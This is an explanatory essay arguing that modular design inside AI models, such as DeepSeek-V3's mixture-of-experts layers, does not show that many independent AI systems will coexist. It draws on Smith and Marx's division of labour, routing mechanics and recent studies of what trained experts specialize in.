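# Specialization inside one AI system, and what it says about how many powerful AI systems there will be

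## One AI system or many: the distinction and the argument built on it

Many AI systems divide their work among parts. Some large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contain hundreds of parallel subnetworks, and a small learned component picks a few of them to process each piece of text. In some AI products, one instance of a model plans a task, assigns pieces of it to other instances and assembles the results. Engineers call such designs modular. When one owner controls all the parts, the arrangement is *internal specialization*, a division of labour inside a single system.

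How many powerful AI systems there will be, and whether one will dominate, is a separate question. Forecasters describe the possible answers with two terms from international relations: a *unipolar* world, where one centre of power dominates, and a *multipolar* world, where several centres hold comparable power. A multipolar world of AI would need *independent systems*, meaning AI systems with different owners, each able to refuse, leave or deal with the others.

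Some writers treat modular design as evidence that the future will be multipolar. Nathan Sidney (2025) made this inference in one sentence of *What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that more modular approaches to AI architecture suggest that artificial superintelligence (ASI) might develop as "an ecology of specialized agents rather than a monolithic ...". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) characterises ASI as a system with more intelligence and cognitive ability than large organizations of people.

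Sidney offered four supporting reasons. Modular systems use energy more efficiently, which would matter for expansion into space. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so machines scattered across the solar system would have to process information locally. Different environments supply different materials and energy, and each requires its own adaptation. Finally, natural intelligence emerged through specialized systems that interact.

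The speed of light most directly limits control. Light takes about four hours to reach Neptune, so a machine there could not wait for orders from Earth. But a machine can act on its own judgement and still serve its owner, as the captains of sailing ships did for admiralties that were months away. Sidney also allowed for a "meta-coordinating" entity that would look after the stability of the whole. An entity with enough authority to do that would give the ecology a centre, which might bring it close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

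In a comment under the post, Sidney used the "paradox of the plankton" to explain the ecological comparison. Many species of plankton live on a few shared resources, although theory predicts that the best competitor will drive out the rest. But plankton species reproduce separately, compete with one another, and have no owner assigning their roles, and modular architecture does not create these conditions.

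*How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs*, an earlier post on the same forum, apparently from 2023, reached a similar picture through software engineering. It compares two ways to make video essays automatically. A developer could train one large network on existing videos, or chain together a chatbot that writes the script, a program that reads it aloud and an image generator. The chain was feasible at the time, while the single network would probably have produced nonsense. Similarly, ChatGPT often made illegal chess moves, but anyone could turn it into a superhuman player by passing the game to Stockfish, a dedicated chess engine. General models have improved a great deal since then, so the more durable point is that a dedicated engine needs far less computing power for the same job.

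The post compares the resulting system to a corporation in which a manager AI contracts out tasks to expert AIs. A corporation legally owns everything its departments make, however many departments it has. The post introduces a second owner only when it suggests that developers might lease specialist AIs from other companies.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the forecast runs as follows.

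1. Specialization pays. On complex work, a group of narrow specialists gives better or cheaper results than one generalist.
2. Specialists trade. Each lacks most skills, so each obtains from others what it does badly itself.
3. Therefore there will be many AI systems. Specialists that depend on one another will coexist, and no single system will dominate.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, says that a team of specialized language models can outperform a single generalist model on complex tasks, as a team of human specialists does on an engineering project. It also recommends teams because they can work in parallel and because a lone agent is a single point of failure, but identical copies running side by side would provide both benefits without specialization. *Position* (2026), which favours reaching general intelligence through many cooperating agents,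 concedes that no theoretical proof yet shows this approach to be better overall than a single large model.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the fullest recent case for the whole chain of argument in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind. They propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any task that people routinely perform, may first appear as a "patchwork": a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them general on its own. They argue that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. That demand supports many specialized agents, which gives builders reason to improve the software that routes each task to a suitable one. Shared communication standards make it cheaper for agents to find and use one another, and in a market agents could buy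 the skills they lack. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature and decentralised economy of agents.

This view does not depend on any one company's design choices. If buyers keep preferring cheap specialists, and connecting them costs little, a network of many suppliers could surpass any single model without anybody planning it. Tomašev and colleagues worry about this case because no developer would be able to test the whole network before it became capable.

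The paper's example, though, fits either kind of world. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others, has to produce a financial report. It sends one agent to search for news and company filings, another to extract figures from them and a third to run the analysis in code, and then it writes the summary. This is internal specialization if one bank runs all four agents, but it is trade between two independent parties if a data vendor owns the search agent and charges for each query. The work happens in the same order either way, and the report may read the same.

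Price is similarly ambiguous. Small models cost less than large ones, which gives buyers a reason to use many models, but the company that trains the large model can also train and sell the small ones. Tomašev and colleagues also note that cooperating agents may be copies of a single base model, which would reduce misalignment among them. A market of rival suppliers would have less of this advantage. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an open question which forms of organisation will arise, and when. Genewein and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, treat large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling up AGI, new paradigms and recursive self-improvement. They expect that several of these could run in parallel.

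The claim that specialists trade rests on the economic idea of *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less of other output to make that good than another producer would. Producers that differ in this way can both gain by specializing and trading, even if one of them is better at making everything.

Here is how this works in an invented example with two AI systems. System A can review 24 programs or translate 12 documents in a day, while the weaker system B can review 6 or translate 6. A gives up two reviews for every translation and B gives up one, so B has the comparative advantage in translation. If each system splits its day evenly between the two jobs, together they produce 15 reviews and 9 translations. If B only translates, and A translates for a quarter of the day and reviews for the rest, they produce 18 reviews and the same 9 translations.

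Specialization yields the three extra reviews no matter who owns A and B. Two owners would have to bargain over them, while a single owner would order the same schedule and keep all three. So the gain from specialization asserted in step 1 does not determine whether the specialists have separate owners. The numbers also depend on A's time being scarce. If A's owner could run a second copy of A on B's hardware at the same cost, the copy would replace B, which is why the price of running large models matters so much to the argument of Tomašev and colleagues.

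Evidence from inside one system therefore supports only step 1. When a company builds a model from many subnetworks, or a product from many cooperating instances, and it does better than an undivided design, the company learns that dividing the work helps. But the parts of the system don't trade with one another. A planning instance assigns work to the other instances, which have no customers elsewhere. Step 2 needs evidence that separate owners offer specialist AI to one another and find it worthwhile to buy instead of build. Step 3 needs further evidence, since trade does not make the traders equal. One dominant system could buy services from hundreds of small suppliers and remain dominant.

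Even some advocates of distributed AI do not count the parts of one model as separate AI systems. *The Next Intelligence Explosion Will Be Distributed*, a post on the forum of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, favours many specialized agents on small local devices over one giant model. It mentions a model with 896 "experts", the engineers' name for the parallel subnetworks described above, and calls them "clones of the same mind" because they share training data, architecture and biases. The post is right about their common origin, but "clones" is too strong, because the subnetworks of a trained model end up with different learned contents.

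### The workshop and the society

This distinction came up in economics long before computers. In "Of the Division of Labor", the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop in which ten men made pins. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and a fourth pointed it. There were about eighteen operations in all, so some men did two or three. Together they could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith judged that if they had worked separately and without training in the trade, none of them could have made twenty in a day, and perhaps not even one. He gave three reasons for the difference: a man who repeats one operation gets faster at it, he loses no time changing tasks, and a man who concentrates on one operation is more likely to invent a machine for it.

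Smith used the pin workshop to illustrate the division of labour across the whole economy. He argued that large trades also divide their labour, perhaps more finely, but that observers notice it less because these trades need too many workers to fit in one building.

Karl Marx rejected that view in *Capital Volume One* (1867), arguing that the division of labour in a society and the division in a workshop "differ not only in degree, but also in kind". His example was a cattle-breeder who produces hides, a tanner who turns them into leather and a shoemaker who turns the leather into boots. They are connected because each sells a product to the next. Workers in a pin shop have no product to sell. The owner buys their labour, combines it and sells the pins. The owner also decides how many workers do each operation, whereas independent producers respond to prices and competition.

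Marx's best evidence that work can be finely divided with or without a single owner comes from Swiss watchmaking. A watch needed mainspring makers, dial makers, case makers, screw polishers and dozens of other specialists. In Geneva, some large manufactories put these workers under one capitalist, while in the cantons of Vaud and Neuchâtel independent craftsmen could do the same work. Geneva made 80,000 watches in 1854, less than a fifth of Neuchâtel's output. Marx's explanation was that scattering the work saved the capitalist the expense of a workshop, and that the specialists had few tools they could usefully share. Both places divided the labour finely, so the division of labour could not explain why they organised the trade differently. Whether one firm or many do the work depends on the problem that the economist Ronald Coase later made famous as the question of why firms exist.

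The inference from modularity also has some historical support, because Marx records a case in which division of labour inside firms became division among firms, as well as a case of the reverse. Umbrella manufacturers in New York and Philadelphia once made every part themselves. Gradually, separate industries in different places took over making the parts and sold them to the umbrella makers for assembly. Carriage-making went the other way, since wheelwrights, harness-makers, locksmiths and painters had been independent craftsmen until one capitalist brought them together in a single building. There each gradually lost the ability to practise the full range of his old craft.

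The parts of an AI system are less independent than the workers in a workshop. In Marx's account, workshop owners struggled constantly with insubordinate workers, and whole manufactures moved from country to country as skilled workers emigrated. A subnetwork inside a model cannot leave, so its owner has more control over it than workshop owners had over their workers.

Research on the risks of AI already uses a modern version of the line between workshop and society. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* limits its guidance to organisations that control the configuration and deployment of all the agents involved. Lewis Hammond (2025), in *New Report*, announced a study by staff of the Cooperative AI Foundation and other researchers that separates *miscoordination*, in which agents with shared goals fail to cooperate, from *conflict*, in which differing goals cause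 the failure. (Sidney's post appeared on the same day, and Sidney added a note to say that the study seemed to undercut its optimism.)

Agents can cooperate poorly without being independent. One reader of Hammond's announcement described a simulated settlement of six agents, all running on the same Claude Haiku model. 22% of their decisions concerned whether a field was "free" or "claimed", although the simulation had no ownership rules. The reader stressed that this was a single run of a toy world, but it is still a fair example of miscoordination among agents that one experimenter controlled completely.

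### Five tests of independence

The distinction can be applied to real systems by asking five questions. These are working criteria for comparing cases, based on the contrast Marx drew, and no court or statistical office uses them in this form. In an example from Marx's chapter, the larger English glass manufacturers made their own earthenware melting-pots because the success of the glass depended heavily on the quality of the pot. They could instead have bought the pots from an outside pottery.

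| Independence test | The glassworks' own pot department | An outside pottery |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The glassworks' owner sets its output, staff and methods. | The potter does. The glassworks can only place an order. |
| What did its owner train it for? | Pots that suit this glassworks' furnaces. | Pots that any buyer will pay for. |
| Does it work alone? | It can make pots, but it has no customers or credit of its own. | Yes, as a complete business. |
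| Can it leave? | No. A worker can resign, but the department cannot go over to a rival. | Yes. It can refuse an order or supply a rival. |
| Who gets the gain? | The owner keeps whatever better pots save. | Potter and glassworks divide it through the price. |

Control over a part of an AI system means the power to change its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), rewrite its instructions or switch it off. The question about training is whether the developer trained the part for a job of its own or only to contribute to the output of the whole. A part works alone if it still does something useful after an engineer removes it from the system. Current AI models have no legal standing to sign or break a contract, so the question about leaving is whether the part's owner can withdraw it from this system and offer it to another. The gain is whatever the combined system earns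 or saves beyond what its parts would separately.

When the answers conflict, control and the ability to leave should matter most. Some of the Swiss watch workers worked at home unsupervised, but they worked for a capitalist who collected the parts, and Marx considered their position very different from that of a craftsman with his own customers. A capable model that a company buys outright and builds into its product is in much the same position, since it could work alone but its owner decides whether it will. Outside suppliers can also be less free than they look. A pottery that has fitted all its kilns to the needs of one glassworks has the legal right to refuse an order, but refusing may bankrupt it.

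## How a mixture-of-experts layer divides the work: DeepSeek-V3

Some language models contain parallel subnetworks called "experts", which sound more like independent specialists than any other part of an AI system. A layer that contains them is a *mixture-of-experts layer*. One of the best documented models with these layers is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, along with its weights and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

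### From one feed-forward network to many experts

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. The model turns each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and each of its vectors contains 7,168 numbers.

A layer updates the vector in two stages. The *attention* stage brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect an earlier mention of a river. The *feed-forward* stage then treats each token separately. It runs the token's vector through a small neural network and adds the result to the vector. If u is the vector after attention and F is the feed-forward network, the output h is:

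h = u + F(u)

In an ordinary, or *dense*, model, every token passes through the same network F at a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces F with several networks, E₁, E₂ and so on up to Eₙ, which usually share one structure but each learn their own weights. A component called the *router* picks a few of them for each token.

1. The router holds one learned vector for each expert. It multiplies this vector by the token's vector, number by number, and adds up the products. The total is the expert's score for that token.
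2. The router keeps the k highest scores. The other experts do no work on this token.
3. The router converts the kept scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process the token's vector. The layer multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results to the original vector.

With g₁, g₂ and so on as the weights, the formula becomes:

h = u + g₁E₁(u) + g₂E₂(u) + … + gₙEₙ(u)

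The weight g is zero for every expert that the router did not choose.

Suppose a layer has four experts, their scores for a token are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2. The router keeps the first two experts. To turn scores into weights, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, used the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to each score and divides each result by their sum. Here e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, so the sum is about 10.11 and the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first expert returns the vector (1, 0) and the second returns (0, 2), the weighted sum is about (0.73, 0.54). The layer adds this to the token's vector, so a token that entered as (3, 1) leaves as about (3.73, 1.54). The next token has a different vector and may go to a different pair of experts.

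DeepSeek-V3 instead converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, which turns 2 and 1 into 0.88 and 0.73, and then divides each number by the sum of the two. The weights are about 0.55 and 0.45, so the second expert contributes more than it would under softmax.

DeepSeek-V3 also has a *shared expert* in each mixture-of-experts layer. Every token passes through it, and the router has no say in the matter. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, the paper that set out the design, gave the reason. Tokens that go to different experts often need some of the same knowledge, and without a common place to store it, several experts each learn it again. With S as the shared expert and 256 others to choose from, the formula for DeepSeek-V3 is:

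h = u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + g₂E₂(u) + … + g₂₅₆E₂₅₆(u)

Dai and colleagues tested how much a small trained model relied on its shared expert. They switched it off and let the router choose one more ordinary expert instead, which kept the amount of computation the same. The model's prediction error on test text, measured as loss, rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which was worse than the 2.060 of a dense model with a tenth of the parameters. However, they removed the shared expert after training. A model built without one would have adapted during training, and a rival design with no shared expert had a loss of 1.867.

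### The size of DeepSeek-V3 and of newer models

The first three layers of DeepSeek-V3 are dense. Each of the other 58 contains 256 ordinary experts and one shared expert, and the router in each layer chooses 8 of the 256 for every token. The model has 14,848 ordinary experts in total. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 256, so two tokens rarely need to use the same combination.

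The model has 671 billion *parameters*, or learned weights, and uses 37 billion of them, called the *active* parameters, for each token. The dimensions in the technical report imply that each expert has about 44 million parameters. Together, the experts would then hold about 98% of the model's parameters, and each one would hold less than 0.01%.

Newer models have the same basic design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes preview versions of two successors, Pro and Flash. The French company Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 with 49 billion active parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'*). It released the weights on 29 October after three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and its model page now lists 52 billion active parameters (Mistral, 2026). The table also includes Mistral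 Large 3, with figures from Mistral (2025), and a model from the American start-up Arcee AI, with figures from The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking, from Arcee AI (2026) | about 400 billion | about 13 billion | 3.3% |
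| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | 1,050 billion | 52 billion | 5.0% |

From DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, the total number of parameters grew by a factor of 2.4, while the number of active parameters grew by a factor of only 1.3. The difference is smaller between Mistral's two models, where the factors are about 1.6 and 1.3.

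The number of experts varies between models. Trinity's router picks 4 of 256 experts. Mistral Small 4, a smaller model, has 128 experts and uses 4 per token, according to Mistral. The Chinese company Alibaba went from 128 experts with 8 active in Qwen3 to 512 with 10 active, plus a shared one, in Qwen3-Next, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen3-Next builds on a faster MoE architecture* (2025). Developers choose these numbers before training, with cost and hardware in mind, and don't have to think of a subject for each expert.

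### More parameters for the same computation

In a dense model, every added parameter adds computation to every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, while the amount the model can store depends on the total. The operator still needs enough memory for all the parameters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out, because the model may use any expert for the next token.

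Dai and colleagues measured the benefit by training several small models on the same 100 billion tokens. A dense model with 0.2 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.060. A mixture-of-experts model with 2 billion parameters, which sent each token to one expert, used the same amount of computation and reached 1.881. Their design used about 50% more computation and reached 1.808, nearly matching the 1.806 of a dense model whose feed-forward layers were sixteen times the standard size. That dense model needed nearly six times as much computation as their design.

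The comparison also included a model with no learned router, in which a fixed rule always sent the same token to the same expert. This model reached a loss of 1.932, which is about 70% of the learned router's improvement over a dense model that used the same amount of computation. Much of the benefit therefore came from having more parameters and some way of dividing tokens among them, without learning which expert suited which token. This makes these models weaker evidence for the benefits of specialization than the full improvement suggests. DeepSeek has since adopted a fixed rule in the first few layers of V4, where V3 had dense networks.

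The savings persisted at larger sizes. A 16-billion-parameter model by Dai and colleagues roughly matched a dense 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, while using about 40% of the computation. It did better on factual questions (64.8% against 59.7% on a trivia test) and worse on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects (45.0% against 48.2%). In DeepSeek's own tests, the version of DeepSeek-V3 without chat training did better on most benchmarks than Meta's dense Llama 3.1, which uses 11 times as many parameters per token. That comparison is weaker evidence for the design because the companies also used different data and training methods.

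These results support Sidney's claim that modular systems are more efficient, at least in computation. But the saving depends on keeping the modules close together. In each layer, the token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results have to travel back before the next layer can start. While training DeepSeek-V3, the company found that communication would take about as much time as computation, so it overlapped the two and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. (DeepSeek has since removed that limit for V4.) If the experts were on different continents and each round trip took a tenth of a second, the 58 layers would need almost six seconds to produce one token. Between Earth and Mars at their closest, a token would take nearly six hours. So this kind of modularity cannot support a forecast of specialists scattered across the solar system.

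### Keeping every expert busy

Training tends to make a router send most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this reinforces itself, because the favoured experts get more training and improve, so the router selects them even more. The other experts learn little. The imbalance also wastes hardware. Developers spread the experts over many chips, so an overloaded expert delays the whole layer and leaves the other chips idle.

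Developers long discouraged uneven use of experts by adding a penalty to the training objective, but too strong a penalty makes the model's predictions worse. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on an adjustable number for each expert, its *bias*, which the router adds to the expert's score when it chooses the top eight. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts the router chooses, and the original scores still determine the weights on their outputs.

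In the toy example, the scores after DeepSeek-V3's squeezing step are about 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27. Suppose the second expert has been overloaded for 110 steps and the other biases are still zero. Its adjusted score is now about 0.621, slightly below the third expert's 0.622, so the token goes to the first and third experts because too many other tokens were going to the second. A popular specialist in a market could similarly raise its price, but here the training software makes the adjustment, and no expert is better or worse off.

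DeepSeek compared the two methods on models of 16 billion and 229 billion parameters, and the bias method scored higher on most benchmarks. DeepSeek's explanation is that the usual penalty pushes the model to use experts evenly within each text, while the bias method balances their use only across a large batch of texts. A long computer program can then use some experts heavily while other documents use the rest. In smaller models, a penalty calculated across the whole batch did as well as the bias method, which supports this explanation, although the differences in loss were tiny (2.253 against 2.258 in one case).

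The correction's fixed step size can cause problems. In Arcee AI's early training runs, some experts fell out of use and the model stopped improving, according to The Decoder. The company traced the problem to a method that applied the same correction whether an expert was slightly or massively overloaded. With 256 experts, the loads kept swinging back and forth. Arcee then made the correction proportional to the imbalance and smoothed it over time. Training became stable, but the company made five other changes at the same time, so the new method may not be the only reason.

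The balancing continues once the model is in use. For the stage that reads a user's text, DeepSeek monitors which experts are busiest and periodically, for example every ten minutes, changes which ones have extra copies on other chips. The stage that writes the answer needs at least 320 chips, of which 256 each hold one ordinary expert from each layer and 64 hold shared experts and extra copies.

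For the largest models, dividing the work among experts favours operators with the most traffic. Chips work efficiently when they process many tokens together, but each expert receives on average only one token in 32. To give every expert 256 tokens at a time, an operator must process about 8,000 tokens at once, which means roughly 8,000 simultaneous conversations. A company with few customers would leave most of its chips underused. Smaller models are much less demanding, and the 16-billion-parameter model by Dai and colleagues fits on a single chip with 40 gigabytes of memory.

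### How the meaning of "expert" changed

The design is older than language models. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published "Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" in the journal *Neural Computation* in 1991. Shazeer and colleagues note that in most later work the mixture was the whole model, with a gate combining the outputs of several networks into the final answer. In 2013, David Eigen and others placed more than one mixture inside a deeper network.

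Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, turned the mixture into a component that engineers could insert between other layers and that chose experts anew at each position in the text. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters. In one series of tests, they raised the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 but kept four active, so the computation stayed roughly constant. The model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity, another measure of prediction error, than models that used similar computation but did not choose among experts.

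By 2024, mixture-of-experts language models usually had 8 or 16 large experts in a layer and sent each token to one or two of them. Dai and colleagues argued that this was too coarse, because an expert that handles an eighth of all text has to learn many unrelated things. They wanted strict specialization, in which "each expert acquires non-overlapping and focused knowledge". So they cut each expert into four smaller ones and had the router choose four times as many, which kept the amount of computation the same. This raised the number of possible combinations from 120 (2 of 16 experts) to more than 4.4 billion (8 of 64). Whether the trained experts specialized in this way has to be tested separately.

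An expert was once one of a handful of networks that made up a model, but it is now part of a single layer. An expert in DeepSeek-V3 therefore cannot read a question or write an answer on its own. Popular explanations are out of date. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for example, describes the architecture as dividing a model into specialised smaller models, "one for maths, one for coding etc."

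DeepSeek does train specialists of the kind this description suggests, but at a different stage, and it also calls them experts. For V4, it took a base model and trained separate versions for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each was a complete language model that could have been a product. DeepSeek then trained one model to reproduce what all of them could do, a technique known as *distillation*. A developer that owns all the specialists can merge them whenever a merged model is more convenient, while independent owners could do so only by agreement.

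### The five tests applied to DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek fully controlled the experts during training. It fixed their number and size, adjusted the biases that determined how much work each received, and decided which ones to copy. Mistral had similar control over Mistral Large 4 and owned the data centres where it trained the model, as Franzen reports.

No expert has its own training objective. During the main phase of training, the model predicts the next token, and the training software measures the error. The software then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have reduced that error. It uses this calculation, called *backpropagation*, to adjust the router and the chosen experts together. An expert in the tenth layer improves only insofar as its output helps later layers, and ultimately the whole model, predict text. The balancing rules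 also influence the experts, but they too serve the efficiency of the whole model.

An expert is not useful alone, because it receives 7,168 numbers and returns 7,168 numbers that have meaning only within the model. Each token passes through 9 experts in each of 58 layers, 522 in all, so even a short answer of 500 tokens involves 261,000 expert computations. Between layers, attention combines the results from different tokens. One expert's output soon becomes part of the input to thousands of others, so no part of the answer comes from a single expert.

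For the same reason, an expert would not work in another model. Its owner could copy the 44 million parameters, but the other model's vectors would encode information differently, so the expert's output would be useless. A developer would have to design experts for removal from the start, as in FlexOlmo, a model with separately owned parts, and DeepSeek-V3 does not have experts of this kind.

The gain goes to the model's operator, and to customers to the extent that competition lowers prices. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Mistral Large 4. Nobody has to divide that money among the experts, because the model's owner owns them all.

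DeepSeek and Mistral have published their models' weights, which encourages a world with many AI systems. Other companies can download a model, modify it and run it on their own machines, and each then controls every expert in its copy. If ten companies did this, there would be ten operators, each able to refuse a request from DeepSeek or compete with it. This doesn't depend on the use of experts, since Meta's release of the weights of Llama 3.1, a dense model, had the same effect. A company that keeps its weights secret can remain the only operator even if its model has thousands of experts.

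## What the experts in trained models specialize in

Trained experts don't necessarily specialize the way DeepSeek's designers hoped, or by subject, as popular explanations claim. Since 2024, several teams have examined which tokens the routers in trained models send to which experts. The teams disagree about how much the experts specialize, but few of the experts they describe do anything resembling a human job.

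The dispute goes back to Mixtral, a Mistral model with eight experts in each layer, two of which process each token. Albert Jiang and others at Mistral reported in 2024 that the choice of expert followed syntax more than topic. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), Xi Wang, Soufiane Hayou and Eric Nalisnick consider Mixtral an exception, because the developers of DeepSeek-V3, OLMoE and other open models saw different kinds of text activate different experts. The three suspect that Mixtral differs because of "sparse upcycling", a shortcut in which a developer starts every expert as a copy of one trained network.

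Researchers disagree about Mixtral. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with small models from DeepSeek and Alibaba on labelling emotions in television dialogue, answering exam questions and solving school maths problems, and ranks Mixtral as the most specialized. The paper scores each expert by multiplying how often the router picks it for a task by how decisively the router does so. By the paper's definition a high score marks a specialist, yet it cites Mixtral's unusually low scores as evidence of specialization, so the ranking is hard to rely on. Its broader and more useful finding is that in all three models, general experts did most of the processing and only a minority of experts specialized strongly in one kind of task.

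### The standing committee

Yan Wang, Yitao Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested whether mathematical questions go to one group of experts and legal questions to another. They examined three open models: OLMoE (7 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion). The router chooses from 64 experts per layer in the first two and from 128 in Qwen3. They used the MMLU exam questions and sorted their 57 subjects into nine areas, including mathematics, the humanities, and business and law.

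For each question, they recorded the weight that each layer's router gave to each expert at the last token of the prompt. For each area, they ranked the experts by their average weight over all its questions and kept the top six for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the top eight for the other two models, which is how many experts the router normally picks for a token. Then they compared the areas in pairs using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

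Suppose the top eight experts for mathematics and the top eight for law have seven in common. Nine different experts appear on at least one list, so the similarity is 7/9, or about 0.78. Identical lists score 1, and two random lists of eight from 128 experts would score about 0.03. All three models averaged about 0.87, so two areas typically shared seven or all eight of their top eight experts. The lowest figure was 0.53, in Qwen3.

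The team then looked for a "standing committee" in each layer, a small group of experts that dominates whatever the subject. To qualify, an expert had to be among the top experts in at least eight of the nine areas. The team then kept each qualifying expert that no other beat on both average rank and steadiness of rank. The representative committees in the main results had two to five members. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight, compared with about 6% under an even split.

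That figure is the highest in the main audit. OLMoE's committees never received more than 44% of the routing weight. In 21 of the 90 audited layers, the committee was a single expert with between 14% and 24% of the weight. The selection rule keeps committees small because it discards any expert that scores below another on both counts. The share of routing weight is therefore better evidence of concentration than the size of the committee.

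The researchers looked at which tokens activated the members of each committee. Words such as "which", "what" and "suppose" went to committee members in several areas, as did question marks and common words like "the" and "in". Chemical symbols, biomedical names and financial jargon were spread over many other experts. The researchers concluded that the committee handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, while experts outside it supply domain knowledge. So despite its title, their paper allows for specialization outside the committee.

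They also tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite needed its committees by suppressing the committee's weights in one layer at a time and scaling up the weights of the remaining experts. The unmodified model answered 39% of the MMLU questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 12% with the committee suppressed in layer 2, 9% in layer 10 and 3% in layer 26. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%.

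These drops probably reflect a general breakdown more than lost knowledge, because the damaged model scored far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try removing random experts, or other experts that the router uses equally often. Without that comparison, the test shows that the model depends on heavily used experts, but not that the committee has a special role. The researchers also note that they studied only a few models and mostly used exam questions, which may not represent conversation, coding or long reasoning. All three models are much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

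The team repeated part of the audit on web text in ten languages and again found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with between 12% and 66% of the weight. They took this as a sign that committees are a general feature of these models. But the members often changed. In six of the 14 layers where the paper lists committees for both kinds of text, the two committees have no expert in common. An expert can therefore be in the committee for exam questions in every subject but not in the one for web text.

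Load balancing supports this, since it works against any expert that dominates all text. The researchers suggest that it counteracts the model's natural tendency to centralise. It is also possible that the router uses its experts fairly evenly overall, and that the concentration is strongest at the last token of a prompt, where they measured it.

### Experts with very small jobs

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found much more specialization, but in tasks far narrower than a school subject. They studied every expert in 14 layers from OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each expert, they collected 20 passages in which it changed a token's vector by an especially large amount. They gave a language model these passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely, and asked it to describe the expert's role in one sentence.

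As a test, a language model then received each description with 20 other passages and had to identify the half that had activated the expert. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts' roles were often surprisingly specific.

| Expert | Role that the researchers identified |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Completing chemical and biological terms with endings such as "-amine" or "-ase" |
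| ERNIE-4.5, layer 15, expert 0 | Continuing a phrase after a linking word such as "and" |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Citations and wording in patents and legal documents |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| OLMoE, layer 14, expert 59 | Rules and abbreviations from tabletop role-playing games |
| Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | The provinces, counties and districts of Iran |

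The patent expert comes closest to a profession, but it works by making words such as "patents", "applications" and "inventor" more likely in a legal document. A patent attorney also has to understand the invention, compare it with earlier ones and decide what to claim, and no single expert in the table does anything like that.

To check whether experts influenced the output as described, Herbst and colleagues wrote 20 test sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts. In one, "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should activate on the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight biggest contributors to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. That is not strong evidence of specialization, because OLMoE picks 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an average expert is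 idle 87.5% of the time.

They also measured specialization without relying on descriptions. They sorted the model's vocabulary into 10 broad groups, then into increasingly fine ones, up to 5,000. In OLMoE's late layers, the experts' outputs looked much more specialized with 5,000 groups than with 10, and they concluded that experts perform precise tasks rather than cover broad fields. Part of the difference is mathematical, though, because dividing the same words more finely almost always reveals larger departures from the average.

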